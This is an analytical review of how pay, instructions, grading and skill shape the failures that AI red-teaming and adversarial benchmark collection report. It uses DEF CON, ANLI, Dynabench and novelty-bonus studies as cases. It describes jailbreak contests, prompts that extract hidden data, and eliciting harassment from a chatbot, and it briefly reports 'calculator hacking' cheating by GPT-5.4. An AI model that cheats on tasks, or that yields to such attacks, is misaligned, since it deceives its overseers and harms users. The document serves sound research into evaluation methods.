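# How incentives and instructions shape what AI red-teamers find

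## How a red-teaming exercise produces its list of failures

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US military wargames, in which some US forces played the enemy, and then to computer security, where red teams staged break-ins. With generative AI, it mostly means provoking a model into hateful, false or dangerous output before users do so, deliberately or by accident. The attacker, who may be a person or another model, is called the red-teamer, and the system under attack is the target model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published exercises, found no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for what a team should disclose afterwards.

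A typical exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The 2,244 visitors who took part each had 50 minutes with chatbots from eight developers and a set of 21 challenges, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. In one challenge, visitors had to talk the chatbot into revealing a hidden credit card number.

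Adversarial data collection is a similar practice in language research. People write inputs meant to make a model fail, and researchers keep the inputs for testing or training. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed writers a passage that defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged ones. One writer added the statement that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model wrongly classified it as following from the passage. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe the general aim as finding examples that a target model will misclassify but another person will not. The second condition matters because a badly written question can make a good model look wrong.

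Both activities end in a list of failures. How much the list reveals about the target model depends on how items got onto it.

### From attempts to accepted reports

Four things are easy to confuse in red-teaming: the attacks people try, the attacks that work, the reports reviewers accept, and the misuse that happens in the real world.

Red-teaming attempts can fail far more often than they succeed. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public attack contests, counted 62,000 successful breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 29, during a month-long challenge held with the UK's AI Security Institute.

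Grading shortens the list further. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the slides that the DEF CON organisers released after the 2023 event, reports 17,469 conversations, of which participants submitted 6,384 for grading and graders accepted 2,702, or 42% of submissions. (The slides print 45.39%, which does not match their own counts.) None of these figures is the number of attacks that worked, because participants submitted a conversation when they believed they had succeeded, and they could overlook a real model failure or submit something that was not a failure.

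These counts don't include real misuse. A scammer has different aims from a convention visitor with 50 minutes to try for a prize, so there is no particular reason to expect the two to try the same things in the same proportions.

A small formula keeps the four apart. Sort attacks into kinds, and for each kind x write:

- q(x) for its share of all attempts. The full set of these shares is the attack distribution.
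- p(x) for the chance that an attempt of that kind works on the target model.
- a(x) for the chance that reviewers accept the report, given that the attack worked.

Out of N attempts, the expected number of accepted reports of kind x is N × q(x) × p(x) × a(x). Dividing q(x)p(x)a(x) by its sum over all kinds gives the expected share of kind x in the final list. Only p(x) concerns the target model, and it also depends on who is attacking.

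Pay mostly affects q(x). A fixed fee per task favours attacks that are quick to write, a bonus per success favours kinds of attack that both work and get accepted, and a bonus for new results steers people away from what others have already found. Pay can also raise p(x) if it makes people more patient with each attack.

Instructions also change q(x) by naming some harms and leaving out others. They can raise p(x) by teaching techniques, and they often fix in advance what reviewers will count as a failure. Skill mainly affects p(x), but it also limits q(x), since red-teamers can't try an attack they haven't thought of. Adjudication, or deciding whether a reported failure counts, sets a(x) directly and then affects q(x) once red-teamers learn which reports are accepted.

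The DEF CON slides show how conversations were distributed across 21 challenges, a rare example of a real q(x). An even split would have given each challenge about 832 conversations. The credit card challenge drew 2,350, or 13% of the total, while a challenge about models overcorrecting in favour of minority groups drew 191, or 1%. Participants saw the challenges in random order, so position on the screen does not explain the gap. Their preferences and the number of new conversations each challenge required probably explain some of it.

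Acceptance rates also varied by type of failure. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) gives success rates from 76% of submissions for faulty arithmetic down to 20% for getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. These rates cover only submissions, which participants had already screened, and they depend on both how often the chatbot failed and how easily a grader could see the failure. It is easier to check a sum than to judge whether a paragraph excuses forced labour. The rates therefore don't measure how likely the chatbots of 2023 were to fail in each way.

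At the next year's convention, a(x) fed back into q(x). *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes a contest there that offered bounties (payments to outsiders for reports that meet published rules) for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The review panel wanted evidence of systematic flaws, but many participants brought single prompts that had worked once, and the panel sent most reports back. During the first day it added a $50 tier for interesting single prompts, and participants began to mass-produce jailbreaks, attacks that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. By that evening the panel had stopped paying for single jailbreaks and was offering $500 for proof of a more general failure. So a(x) for one kind of attack rose, q(x) followed, and a(x) fell again within a day, for reasons that had little to do with how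 weak OLMo was.

### Two complications

The formula assumes that reviewers never accept a false report. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what happens when they do. Their subject is the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts judged to have made the target fail. If the true rate is α, and the judge correctly flags a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless answers, then the expected reported rate is

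TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When failures are rare, most of the answers a judge flags can be harmless. For example, if an attack works 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 5% of harmless answers, a thousand attempts would yield about 9 real failures and 50 false ones. Differences between judges can also look like differences between target models, and so can a single judge's errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each system's answers, but the reported failure rates average 60% and 46% because the judge's errors raise one rate and lower the other.

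The other complication is what counts as one attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of working per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 sampled answers per request and the other got one. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. With fifty samples per request and the randomness turned up, 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. Repeated tries alone can produce much of the success that people credit to clever attacks, so p(x) means little without the number of tries it covers.

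### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three kinds of attack, A, B and C, work on a target model 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Reviewers accept every attack that works, so a(x) = 1 throughout. Red-teamers split their attempts 60/30/10 across A, B and C, while real misusers split theirs 10/30/60, which is the misuse distribution.

| Kind of attack | Chance of working | Red-team attempts | Failures found | Real misuse attempts | Failures in use |
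|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 30 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| C | 60% | 10 | 6 | 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 100 | 21 | 100 | 46 |

The exercise reports a 21% attack success rate, but misusers succeed 46% of the time on the same model. The list is even less accurate about the mix of failures than about the total. Kind C accounts for 6 of the 21 failures found (29%) but 36 of the 46 failures in use (78%). A developer who set priorities by the number of failures listed under each kind would start with B.

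Now suppose reviewers consider C already known and accept only one in five reports of it. Its expected count falls from 6 to 1.2, and its share of the list falls to about 7%. If the ten attempts at C had gone to B instead, the success rate would be 18%, close to what it was before, but C would be missing from the list. A kind of failure with q(x) = 0 never appears, however prone the model is to it.

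The error can run the other way. Red-teamers who concentrate on whatever works best will report a higher rate than ordinary misusers achieve.

If the exercise kept counts of attempts and successes for each kind, and if someone knew the misuse distribution, they could recover the 46% by averaging the measured p(x) values with the misuse shares as weights. This cannot be done for a kind that nobody tried, because it has no measured p(x). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the general problem. If all of a model's failures occur on inputs that the test almost never includes but users enter almost all the time, the test finds no failures, and the failure rate in use can be anything up to nearly 100%. Ruling this out requires a separate assumption that links the test inputs to the real ones.

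For example, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA (2026), compared English and Khmer attempts to extract protected information from a model in a public challenge. Extraction took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but a single plain question worked immediately in Khmer. A team without a Khmer speaker would have had q(x) = 0 for the easiest attack, and would have reported that extraction took about an hour.

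### Three purposes, three attack distributions

Whether a given q(x) is bad depends on the purpose of the exercise. Some exercises try to prove that a failure exists, some to estimate how often it occurs, and some to collect training data. These purposes call for different attempts, which is a problem when one project has all three. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes an effort to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs at the same time.

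One confirmed case is enough to prove that a failure exists, so it makes sense to concentrate on whatever looks most likely to break, even if the attempts are not typical. Kiela and colleagues defend adversarial collection on roughly this ground, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average one for systems that people will rely on in critical settings. But such a search cannot provide reassurance that a system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and it lists the team's make-up and instructions among the factors that affect which risks an exercise covers.

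Estimating how often a model fails requires the opposite of a targeted search. Red-teamers need many attempts, which must follow the distribution of real use or depart from it by known weights. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on one input in a hundred, 299 independent trials are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. The number rises to 2,995 for a failure rate of one in a thousand and 29,956 for one in ten thousand. A model that fails on one input in a thousand still has a 59% chance of showing no failures in 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

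In Kaur's analysis, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. When the question is whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, zero failures in 520 trials is about 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single failure. Once failures are rarer than about one in 750, the single failure is stronger evidence. These comparisons assume independent trials, which red teaming rarely provides. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last answer, has run only one trial in Kaur's sense.

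OpenAI has tested how much the choice of prompts affects forecasts of a model's misbehaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared this with the company's "Challenging Prompts", which staff had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. Where a type of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common in use, predictions based on the uniform sample had the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those based on the selected prompts, which is barely better than chance. Since both sets come from real users' conversations, most of the difference is probably due to the selection.

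However, sampling real traffic does not guarantee accuracy. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of a kind of cheating that OpenAI labels "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and later measured 35.2. They attributed most of the error to a test environment that did not match the live product.

Developers sometimes warn readers that error rates on hard test sets do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's testing and risks, includes this warning for a test set that staff built around cases existing models handled badly. Readers can use the scores to compare two models on those hard cases, but not to estimate how many users will encounter a failure.

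Training data needs yet another distribution. A developer wants examples where the model is weak and the existing data are thin, whether or not users often encounter those cases, along with examples of correct behaviour so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Nie and colleagues kept statements that the model had judged correctly in their training set, while their test sets held only errors that other people had confirmed. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on when to intervene in the work of an AI agent, describes adding 512 red-teamed records of unsafe behaviour to a training set, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Most of the additions covered faults that agents had rarely committed on their own. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9 times and the share of failures in handling incidents 3.2 times, while the share of violations driven by the user's own request fell. This is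 a reasonable way to fill gaps in training, but the frequencies in the finished set do not show how common these failures are outside it.

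## Paying people to fool a particular model: adversarial NLI and dynamic benchmarks

Natural language inference (NLI) is a reading test for language models. The model gets a short passage and a statement about it, and has to decide whether the statement follows from the passage (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). By 2019 the best models scored above 90% on the standard NLI tests, but some of that accuracy came from accidental patterns in how paid writers phrased the statements. On one of these tests, a model given the statements without the passages could label 72% of them correctly, compared with about a third for guessing.

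Nie and colleagues created Adversarial NLI (ANLI) to make a harder test. They paid people to write statements that a particular model would get wrong, trained a stronger model partly on those statements, and then paid people to fool the new model. They kept counts at each step, so ANLI provides an unusually detailed record of what people do when they earn a success bonus (extra pay for each attack that works).

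### How a round works

Each round has a target model in the loop, which means that writers see a live model's answer and try to make it wrong.

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, gets a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect".
2. The worker writes a statement that deserves that label. The target model labels it immediately, and the worker sees the probability that the model gave to each label.
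3. If the model is wrong, the job ends. If it is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in round one and ten times in later rounds.
4. Two other people check each statement that fooled the model. If both agree with the writer's label, it counts as a verified error. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie.
5. The researchers train a new model on the collected statements along with older data, and the next round begins.

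Workers earned a standard rate that rose as the rounds got harder, plus a bonus for each verified error. Nie and colleagues don't give the amounts.

One passage in round three is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch and left as the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the story, but the model labeled it neutral.

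The first target was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The later targets were copies of RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT from 2019.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Source texts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides |
| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
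| Verified errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean time per verified error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

The slight rise in round three comes from the new sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the verified error rate fell again, to 6.9%.

Verification mattered more as the target models improved. Verifiers confirmed 62% of apparent errors in round one, but only 49% in each of rounds two and three. Without verification, about half of the errors recorded in those later rounds would have been wrong or disputed.

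The test sets contain only verified errors, so the round-one BERT model scores 0% on the round-one test. A much better model that failed once in a thousand attempts would also score 0% on a test built from its own errors. The 18.3% figure, by contrast, measures how often BERT failed under attack.

In rounds two and three, the target was a group of RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points, and the software picked one at random for each turn. A model could correctly label a statement that had fooled another, so the targets scored above zero on their own tests. Their scores of 19.3% and 20.4% were well below the 33% expected from guessing.

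### Did writers follow the model's weaknesses?

Writers who earn a bonus for errors should move towards whatever the current target model gets wrong. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*) had a linguist code the kinds of reasoning each of 3,200 verified errors from the three rounds required. A second linguist recoded 200 of them and agreed on 92% of the judgements about broad types. Numerical reasoning, such as working out someone's age from two dates, appeared in 40.8% of items in round one, 38.5% in round two and 20.3% in round three.

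Williams and colleagues suggest that the small drop in round two may have happened because BERT was bad with numbers, writers took advantage of this, and the trick stopped working once later models had trained on the results. There is some evidence that the models improved. The round-three model gave the correct label a higher average probability on round two's numerical items than on any other broad type of item from that round.

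However, round three also changed the source texts. The share of passages containing a number was 72% in round one, 73% in round two and 42% in round three, and it is hard to write a trick about dates when the passage contains no dates. Williams and colleagues report a numerical share of 39.7% for Wikipedia, 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction.

Wikipedia supplied all 1,000 coded items in each of the first two rounds and 200 of the 1,200 in round three. If the 39.7% covers all 2,200 of these, about 873 are numerical. Subtracting the 408 from round one and the 385 from round two leaves about 80 of the 200 in round three, or 40%. The numerical share on Wikipedia passages therefore hardly changed over three rounds, and the new sources account for nearly all of the overall fall. With only 200 items in round three, the margin of error is about seven points either way,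 so the share on Wikipedia passages could have fallen modestly but not by half.

The same calculation for inferences the coders called basic (negation, comparison, idiom and so on) gives 31% in round one, 41% in round two and about 42% in round three. The rise between the first two rounds is better evidence that writers adapted to a new target, because the source texts were of the same kind, although round two also allowed more tries and paid more.

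These shares are also an unreliable record of what writers tried, because the coded items are all verified errors. Each share therefore reflects q(x)p(x)a(x), from the formula in the previous section, rather than q(x), the share of attempts.

A randomised study of question answering can separate these. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write five questions that could be answered from the opening of a Wikipedia article. They randomly assigned workers to write against a live BERT model, against a live ELECTRA model, or with no model. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Workers facing a model also earned $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so someone who fooled it all five times doubled their pay.

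For one set of passages, the researchers compared 1,130 questions from the group with no model, 1,130 drawn at random from the BERT group whether or not they had worked, and 1,130 that had fooled BERT. The counts by first word were:

| First word | No model | Tried against BERT | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

Comparing the first two columns shows how people changed what they attempted, and comparing the last two shows what worked. Writers facing BERT asked about 30% fewer "when" questions than writers with no model, and the ones they did ask succeeded about half as often as their questions overall. Because workers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the mix of attacks shifts towards the target's weaknesses. It doesn't show whether the money or the live feedback caused the shift, because no group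 had one without the other.

### No model, a fixed model and an updated model

ANLI ran for three rounds and had no comparison group. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds with three separate groups of 104 to 121 workers each. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, collected 550 new statements per group in each round, and reduced the labels to two.

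One group wrote without a model, another wrote against a model that stayed the same, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Only the workers who faced a model earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it and passed a check by other workers. The paper does not give the amounts, but it reports that pay was above the US minimum wage.

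The fixed model was about as easy to fool in round twenty as in round one, while the updated model became harder to fool. Writers facing the updated model also wrote more complex sentences as the rounds went on, but the other groups did not. Their statements averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.9 for writers facing the fixed model and 10.1 for those with no model. Writers can keep reusing a trick against a fixed model, and neither group facing a model could earn a bonus for finding a new one.

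To compare the three collections as training data, eight researchers wrote 1,000 test statements about the same ten passages without interacting with a model. Over the first four rounds, training on the no-model data gave the best results. By round twenty, training on the updated-model data gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on the no-model data, which implies that the no-model data gave about 79%. The fixed-model data gave a result between the two, and people scored 93.2%.

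Attacking a model produced better training data here, but only after many rounds, and each example cost about twice as much. Updating the target model had a statistically significant advantage over leaving it fixed, but a smaller one than the cost and the advantage of either method over using no model would suggest. A team that ran only two or three rounds could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't work.

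### Dynabench and results on data from elsewhere

These later studies used Dynabench, a website where people try to fool current models and researchers use the results to test and train new ones. Kiela and colleagues launched it with four tasks and reported verified error rates of 33% for NLI, 34% for question answering, 35% for sentiment and 44% for hate speech. They warn against comparing the tasks because the models and interfaces differ. The NLI figure is also hard to reconcile with ANLI, whose three rounds make up nearly all of the Dynabench NLI collection but have an overall verified error rate of 9.5%. The most likely explanation is that the two papers count attempts differently.

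The harder test for all of these projects is whether their data help models handle text that nobody wrote to fool them, and the findings conflict.

Wallace and colleagues found that, on two outside NLI tests, models trained on any of their three collections did about as well as each other and as the model they had started from.

Kaushik and colleagues found that models usually did worse on outside datasets after training on adversarial questions than after training on the same number of ordinary ones. Of the 12 datasets they tested, BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine, and by more than ten percentage points on six of those. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. Training on a random sample of adversarial attempts,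 successful or not, gave 30.3%. So trying to fool the model made the questions less useful as training data, and keeping only the successful attempts made them even less useful.

Training on adversarial questions did improve performance on other adversarial tests. After training on questions that fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 21.9% on questions that earlier writers had designed to fool RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

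A later study of the same task, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), instead found an advantage for adversarial questions. It trained models on 2,000 questions of each type and averaged their scores over outside datasets from the same collection. Models trained on adversarial questions scored 58.8, and those trained on ordinary questions scored 52.0. The paper suggests that adversarial data help most when there isn't much of it. That may hold for question answering, but in the NLI experiment by Wallace and colleagues, ordinary collection worked better when there was little data.

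The difference might be due more to how the studies verified errors. Bartolo and colleagues had three people check every question and paid the bonus only for confirmed errors. Kaushik and colleagues paid for any answer that the software scored as wrong, and checked about a fifth of the questions. They discarded all the work of anyone whose questions failed the check too often, but the payment rule still gave workers some reason to write confusing questions. One worker ignored the instructions and asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the passage. Neither study directly tested whether verification explains the difference.

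The ANLI results suggest that the gains from training on adversarial data depend on which attacks people happened to try. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on a set of NLI "stress tests", each aimed at one known difficulty, before and after adding the ANLI data to its training. Accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62% to 81%, and numbers were far more common in ANLI statements than in the ordinary training data. Accuracy rose by four or five points on antonyms and by less than one point, or not at all, on length, negation, word overlap and spelling errors. Accuracy on the standard NLI tests stayed about the same.

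Kiela and colleagues report that after four rounds, the final hate speech model scored 94% on HateCheck, a diagnostic test built by other researchers. The project hired and trained its own analysts instead of using crowdworkers. For about half of the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a minimally changed version with the opposite label. No comparison group wrote entries without a model to fool, so it isn't clear how much the adversarial setup contributed.

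Kiela and colleagues recommend training on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data, and the question-answering results mostly support this. Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 ordinary questions to each training set. BERT's score on the biomedical questions then rose to 31.7% with the set of successful attacks and 38.8% with the set of new ordinary questions, which narrowed the gap from about 12 points to seven.

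### Writing assistants and practice

How often people fool a model also depends on the help they get. Bartolo and colleagues gave some writers an assistant, a second model that suggests questions for the writer to accept, edit or ignore. Base pay was the same in every version of the task. Without an assistant, writers who were offered a bonus for fooling the target model did so with 1.86% of their questions. With the most effective assistant, the rate was 9.53%, and the time per verified error fell from 81 minutes to 13.

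That assistant suggested answers as well as questions, and it showed the questions that the target handled worst first. In effect, the software had already found likely failures and the writers edited them. With an assistant that ranked its suggestions this way, even writers who had no target to fool and no bonus reached 4.02%, more than double the rate of unaided writers who were paid to succeed.

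Fooling the model more often did not produce better training data, as measured on outside datasets. Training on data from the set-up with the 9.53% fooling rate gave a score of 55.5 on those datasets, compared with 58.8 for data from adversarial writers with no assistant. A higher fooling rate may only mean that writers relied more on the kinds of question the assistant tends to produce.

Practice seems to help too, though the evidence is thin. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe writing 100 questions for a Dynabench competition. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing. When they worked alone, none of their questions fooled the model in the first session, but 44%, 50% and 61% did in the next three. Only 49 questions came from these solo sessions, and the writers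 could skip any passage that looked unpromising. They recommend letting writers do trial runs before data collection starts.

They succeeded far more often per question than the unaided crowdworkers who faced a closely related model in the study by Bartolo and colleagues. But they spent about 11 minutes on each solo question, while the crowdworkers spent about one. Measured by time, the difference shrinks to roughly threefold, with one success every 26 minutes compared with one every 81 minutes for the crowdworkers. The 26-minute figure also includes successes that nobody had yet verified. A fooling rate per question is therefore a poor measure of skill unless the time spent on each question is also reported.

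Romero Diaz and colleagues learned, among other things, how to work with Dynabench's scoring rule, which counted the model as correct if enough words in its answer overlapped with the writer's. At first the rule worked against them, and the software marked the model right in ten cases where they thought it was wrong. They then noticed that the model tended to give short answers, and began asking for things like the "full location" of a television plot. They succeeded in fooling the model when it answered "South Pacific Ocean" and their own answer was a mysterious island somewhere in that ocean. They considered many of their successful questions unnatural and probably of little help in real situations. They suggested that platforms score questions for naturalness, which would give writers a reason to care about it.

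### General weaknesses or one model's quirks

Examples written to fool one model are more useful if they expose errors common to many models, because examples that expose errors specific to that model become obsolete when a new model replaces it.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, trained a range of models on ordinary data and tested them on ANLI and a similar set of adversarial questions. Both sets were harder than ordinary tests for every model. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models did no better than guessing, and only the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa, did clearly better. RoBERTa, the target in those rounds, scored markedly below chance. The researchers call this limited evidence because only two of the models they tested had served as targets.

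Phang and colleagues also ran a related experiment without human writers. They used software to filter four existing tests, removing the items that were easy for a given model, and repeated this with 18 different models. Models almost always dropped in the rankings on a test filtered using the same base model, and none rose. The filtered tests also had a larger share of items on which human labellers had disagreed. The researchers advise against using the target model to measure how hard an adversarial test is.

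The target model's low score does not prove that writers found weaknesses unique to it, though. Selecting items that one model got wrong also selects its unlucky guesses, so that model will look worse than its peers even if they all share the same weaknesses. The scores of models that nobody was attacking are more informative. BERT gets about 86% on one of the standard NLI tests. After training on the first two rounds, it scored 33.4%, no better than guessing, on the round-three items, which writers had aimed at RoBERTa. If those items had captured only weaknesses unique to RoBERTa, BERT should have done much better.

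The advantage of updated-model data also carried over to a different model, though it shrank. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on the statements written against their RoBERTa targets. It scored 83.1% with the no-model data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The 2.7-point gap between the updated-model and no-model data was about half the gap for RoBERTa.

This evidence suggests that models of that period shared most of these errors, though the outside tests show that the errors were less general across kinds of text. Every model can share a weakness that involves sentences few people would write unless paid to. The models compared had also trained on much the same NLI data, so gaps in that data may have caused some of their shared weaknesses.

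Kiela and colleagues accept that the data may depend too heavily on the target model, and propose targeting several different models at once. They also worry that writers will concentrate so much on the latest weakness that newer models lose the ability to handle earlier weaknesses, so they recommend testing on all past rounds as well as the newest. For unnatural text, which these measures do little to address, they point to a trial in their sentiment project in which workers either wrote sentences from scratch or edited sentences from real reviews. The edited sentences were more varied.

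### Current models and current use

All of these scores come from models from 2021 or earlier. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did little better than chance on ANLI, and Williams and colleagues thought at the time that progress might require radically new ideas. That result is now out of date, and none of the studies described here tested anything close to a current model.

A new model's score on the old items would be hard to interpret. The items and their labels have been public for years, so they may well have been in its training data. Some of the labels are also out of date. One item concerns *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and states that the film is both 41 and 15 years old. Entailment was the correct label when someone wrote the item in 2019, but the statement is no longer true. Nie and colleagues expected the test to become less useful and planned to collect new rounds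 when it did. A verified error rate from a fresh round would be more informative about a current model than its score on the old test.

Red-teaming still uses the same basic procedure. The 2023 DEF CON event and Gray Swan's 2025 challenge both put people in front of a live model and counted the attempts that made it fail. The main difference is that those models write free text, whereas ANLI's target models chose from three labels. Nie and colleagues said it was unclear how their method would apply to generated text, since there is no single correct label to check an answer against. Kiela and colleagues proposed several solutions, including asking the writer whether the model's answer was good enough, but this would leave the decision to the person who earns the bonus.

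## Payment rules: per task, per success and per new finding

A writer in the ANLI project could earn the same bonus for the tenth use of a trick as for the first. Other payment rules reward speed, severity or originality. Five are worth distinguishing, though projects can combine them:

- A piece rate is fixed pay per completed task, whatever its quality.
- A success bonus, as in ANLI, rewards each attack that works.
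- A severity-weighted bonus is extra pay that rises with the harmfulness of the output.
- A novelty bonus is extra pay for a result unlike those already found.
- A shared pot is a sum of money that everyone who succeeds at the same task divides between them.

### What each rule rewards

Suppose a red-teamer picks attacks to earn as much per hour as possible. As before, p(x) is the chance that an attack of kind x works, and a(x) is the chance that reviewers accept the report. Let t(x) be the hours one attempt takes, s(x) the average severity of a success on a scale from 0 to 1, and n(x) its novelty on the same scale.

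| Rule | Expected pay | Best way to earn more |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate w | w / t(x) per hour | Work faster |
| Success bonus b | b × p(x)a(x) / t(x) per hour | Repeat what works |
| Severity-weighted bonus b | b × p(x)a(x)s(x) / t(x) per hour | Repeat what works and does more harm |
| Novelty bonus b | b × p(x)a(x)n(x) / t(x) per hour, where n(x) falls as similar findings pile up | Move on to something new |
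| Shared pot S | S / number of winners, once per task | Succeed where others fail |

Crowdworkers on piece rates have sometimes saved time with fill-in-the-blank attacks, which reuse one template with a few words changed.

A success bonus makes p(x) matter but gives people no reason to drop a trick that works. Whether they should look for a better one depends on how much time they have. Suppose a known trick takes five minutes, works 30% of the time and pays $2 per success, or $7.20 an hour. Suppose also that an hour of searching has a 20% chance of finding a trick that works twice as often. The search costs $7.20 in lost earnings and adds an expected $1.44 to each hour that remains afterwards, so it pays only if more than five hours remain. Under this rule, someone with a 50-minute slot, like the visitors to DEF CON in 2023, would do best to stick with the first trick that works.

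The effect of a severity-weighted bonus depends on how the project treats repeats. Suppose it pays only for the most severe output in each session. If the highest severity so far is m, one more attempt adds an expected b × E[max(s − m, 0)] to the bonus, where b is the bonus per point of severity and s is the severity of the new output. Repeating a trick at the same severity earns nothing more in that session, so people have a reason to look for more severe outputs, but they can still reuse the trick for pay in the next session.

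A novelty bonus reduces the value of a trick once somebody has used it. If repeats paid nothing in the example above, the known trick would earn $2 once and searching would make sense straight away. But the project needs a measure of novelty, and people will chase whatever scores as new.

### Two experiments with a novelty bonus

Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter tested a novelty bonus in two experiments in April and July 2025. Their results form a chapter of Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026). They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. The first had 521 participants and the second 554, all based in the US and recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants.

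Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model from 2023, and tried to get harassing text out of it by any method they liked. Software gave every reply from the model two scores:

- The harassment score h came from OpenAI's moderation tool and ran from 0 to 1.
- The novelty score n compared the reply with all earlier replies that anyone in the same group had obtained. The software turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and found the distance to the nearest earlier one.

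The novelty score is based on the smallest value of 1 − cos(e, e_j), where e is the embedding of the new reply and e_j is the embedding of an earlier one. A score of 0 means the group already had a nearly identical reply. Earlier replies from the same chat did not count, so people could refine an attack without lowering their own score.

The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group, which saw only the harassment score, or to a novelty group, which saw both scores. The best-paying reply in each chat determined the bonus:

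- Control group, both experiments: fixed pay + B × h
- Novelty group, first experiment: fixed pay + B × h × n, with n between 0 and 1
- Novelty group, second experiment: fixed pay + B × h × n, with n between 1 and 2

B was the same for both groups. The experiments used two scales because multiplying by a novelty score below 1 cuts the bonus, so the novelty group in the first experiment might have done worse simply because they earned less and tried less hard. In the second experiment, the novelty group earned at least as much as the control group for the same level of harassment. If the result was the same under both scales, low pay was unlikely to be the cause.

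The main outcome in both experiments was novelty-weighted harassment, the harassment score h multiplied by the novelty score n, with n on a 0-to-1 scale. For each person, the researchers took the highest product for any reply in each of three chats and averaged the three values.

| | First: control | First: novelty bonus | Second: control | Second: novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
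| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

People paid for novelty produced replies that were no more novel than the control group's and clearly less harassing. They also did worse on the combined measure, even though the control group had no incentive to do well on half of it.

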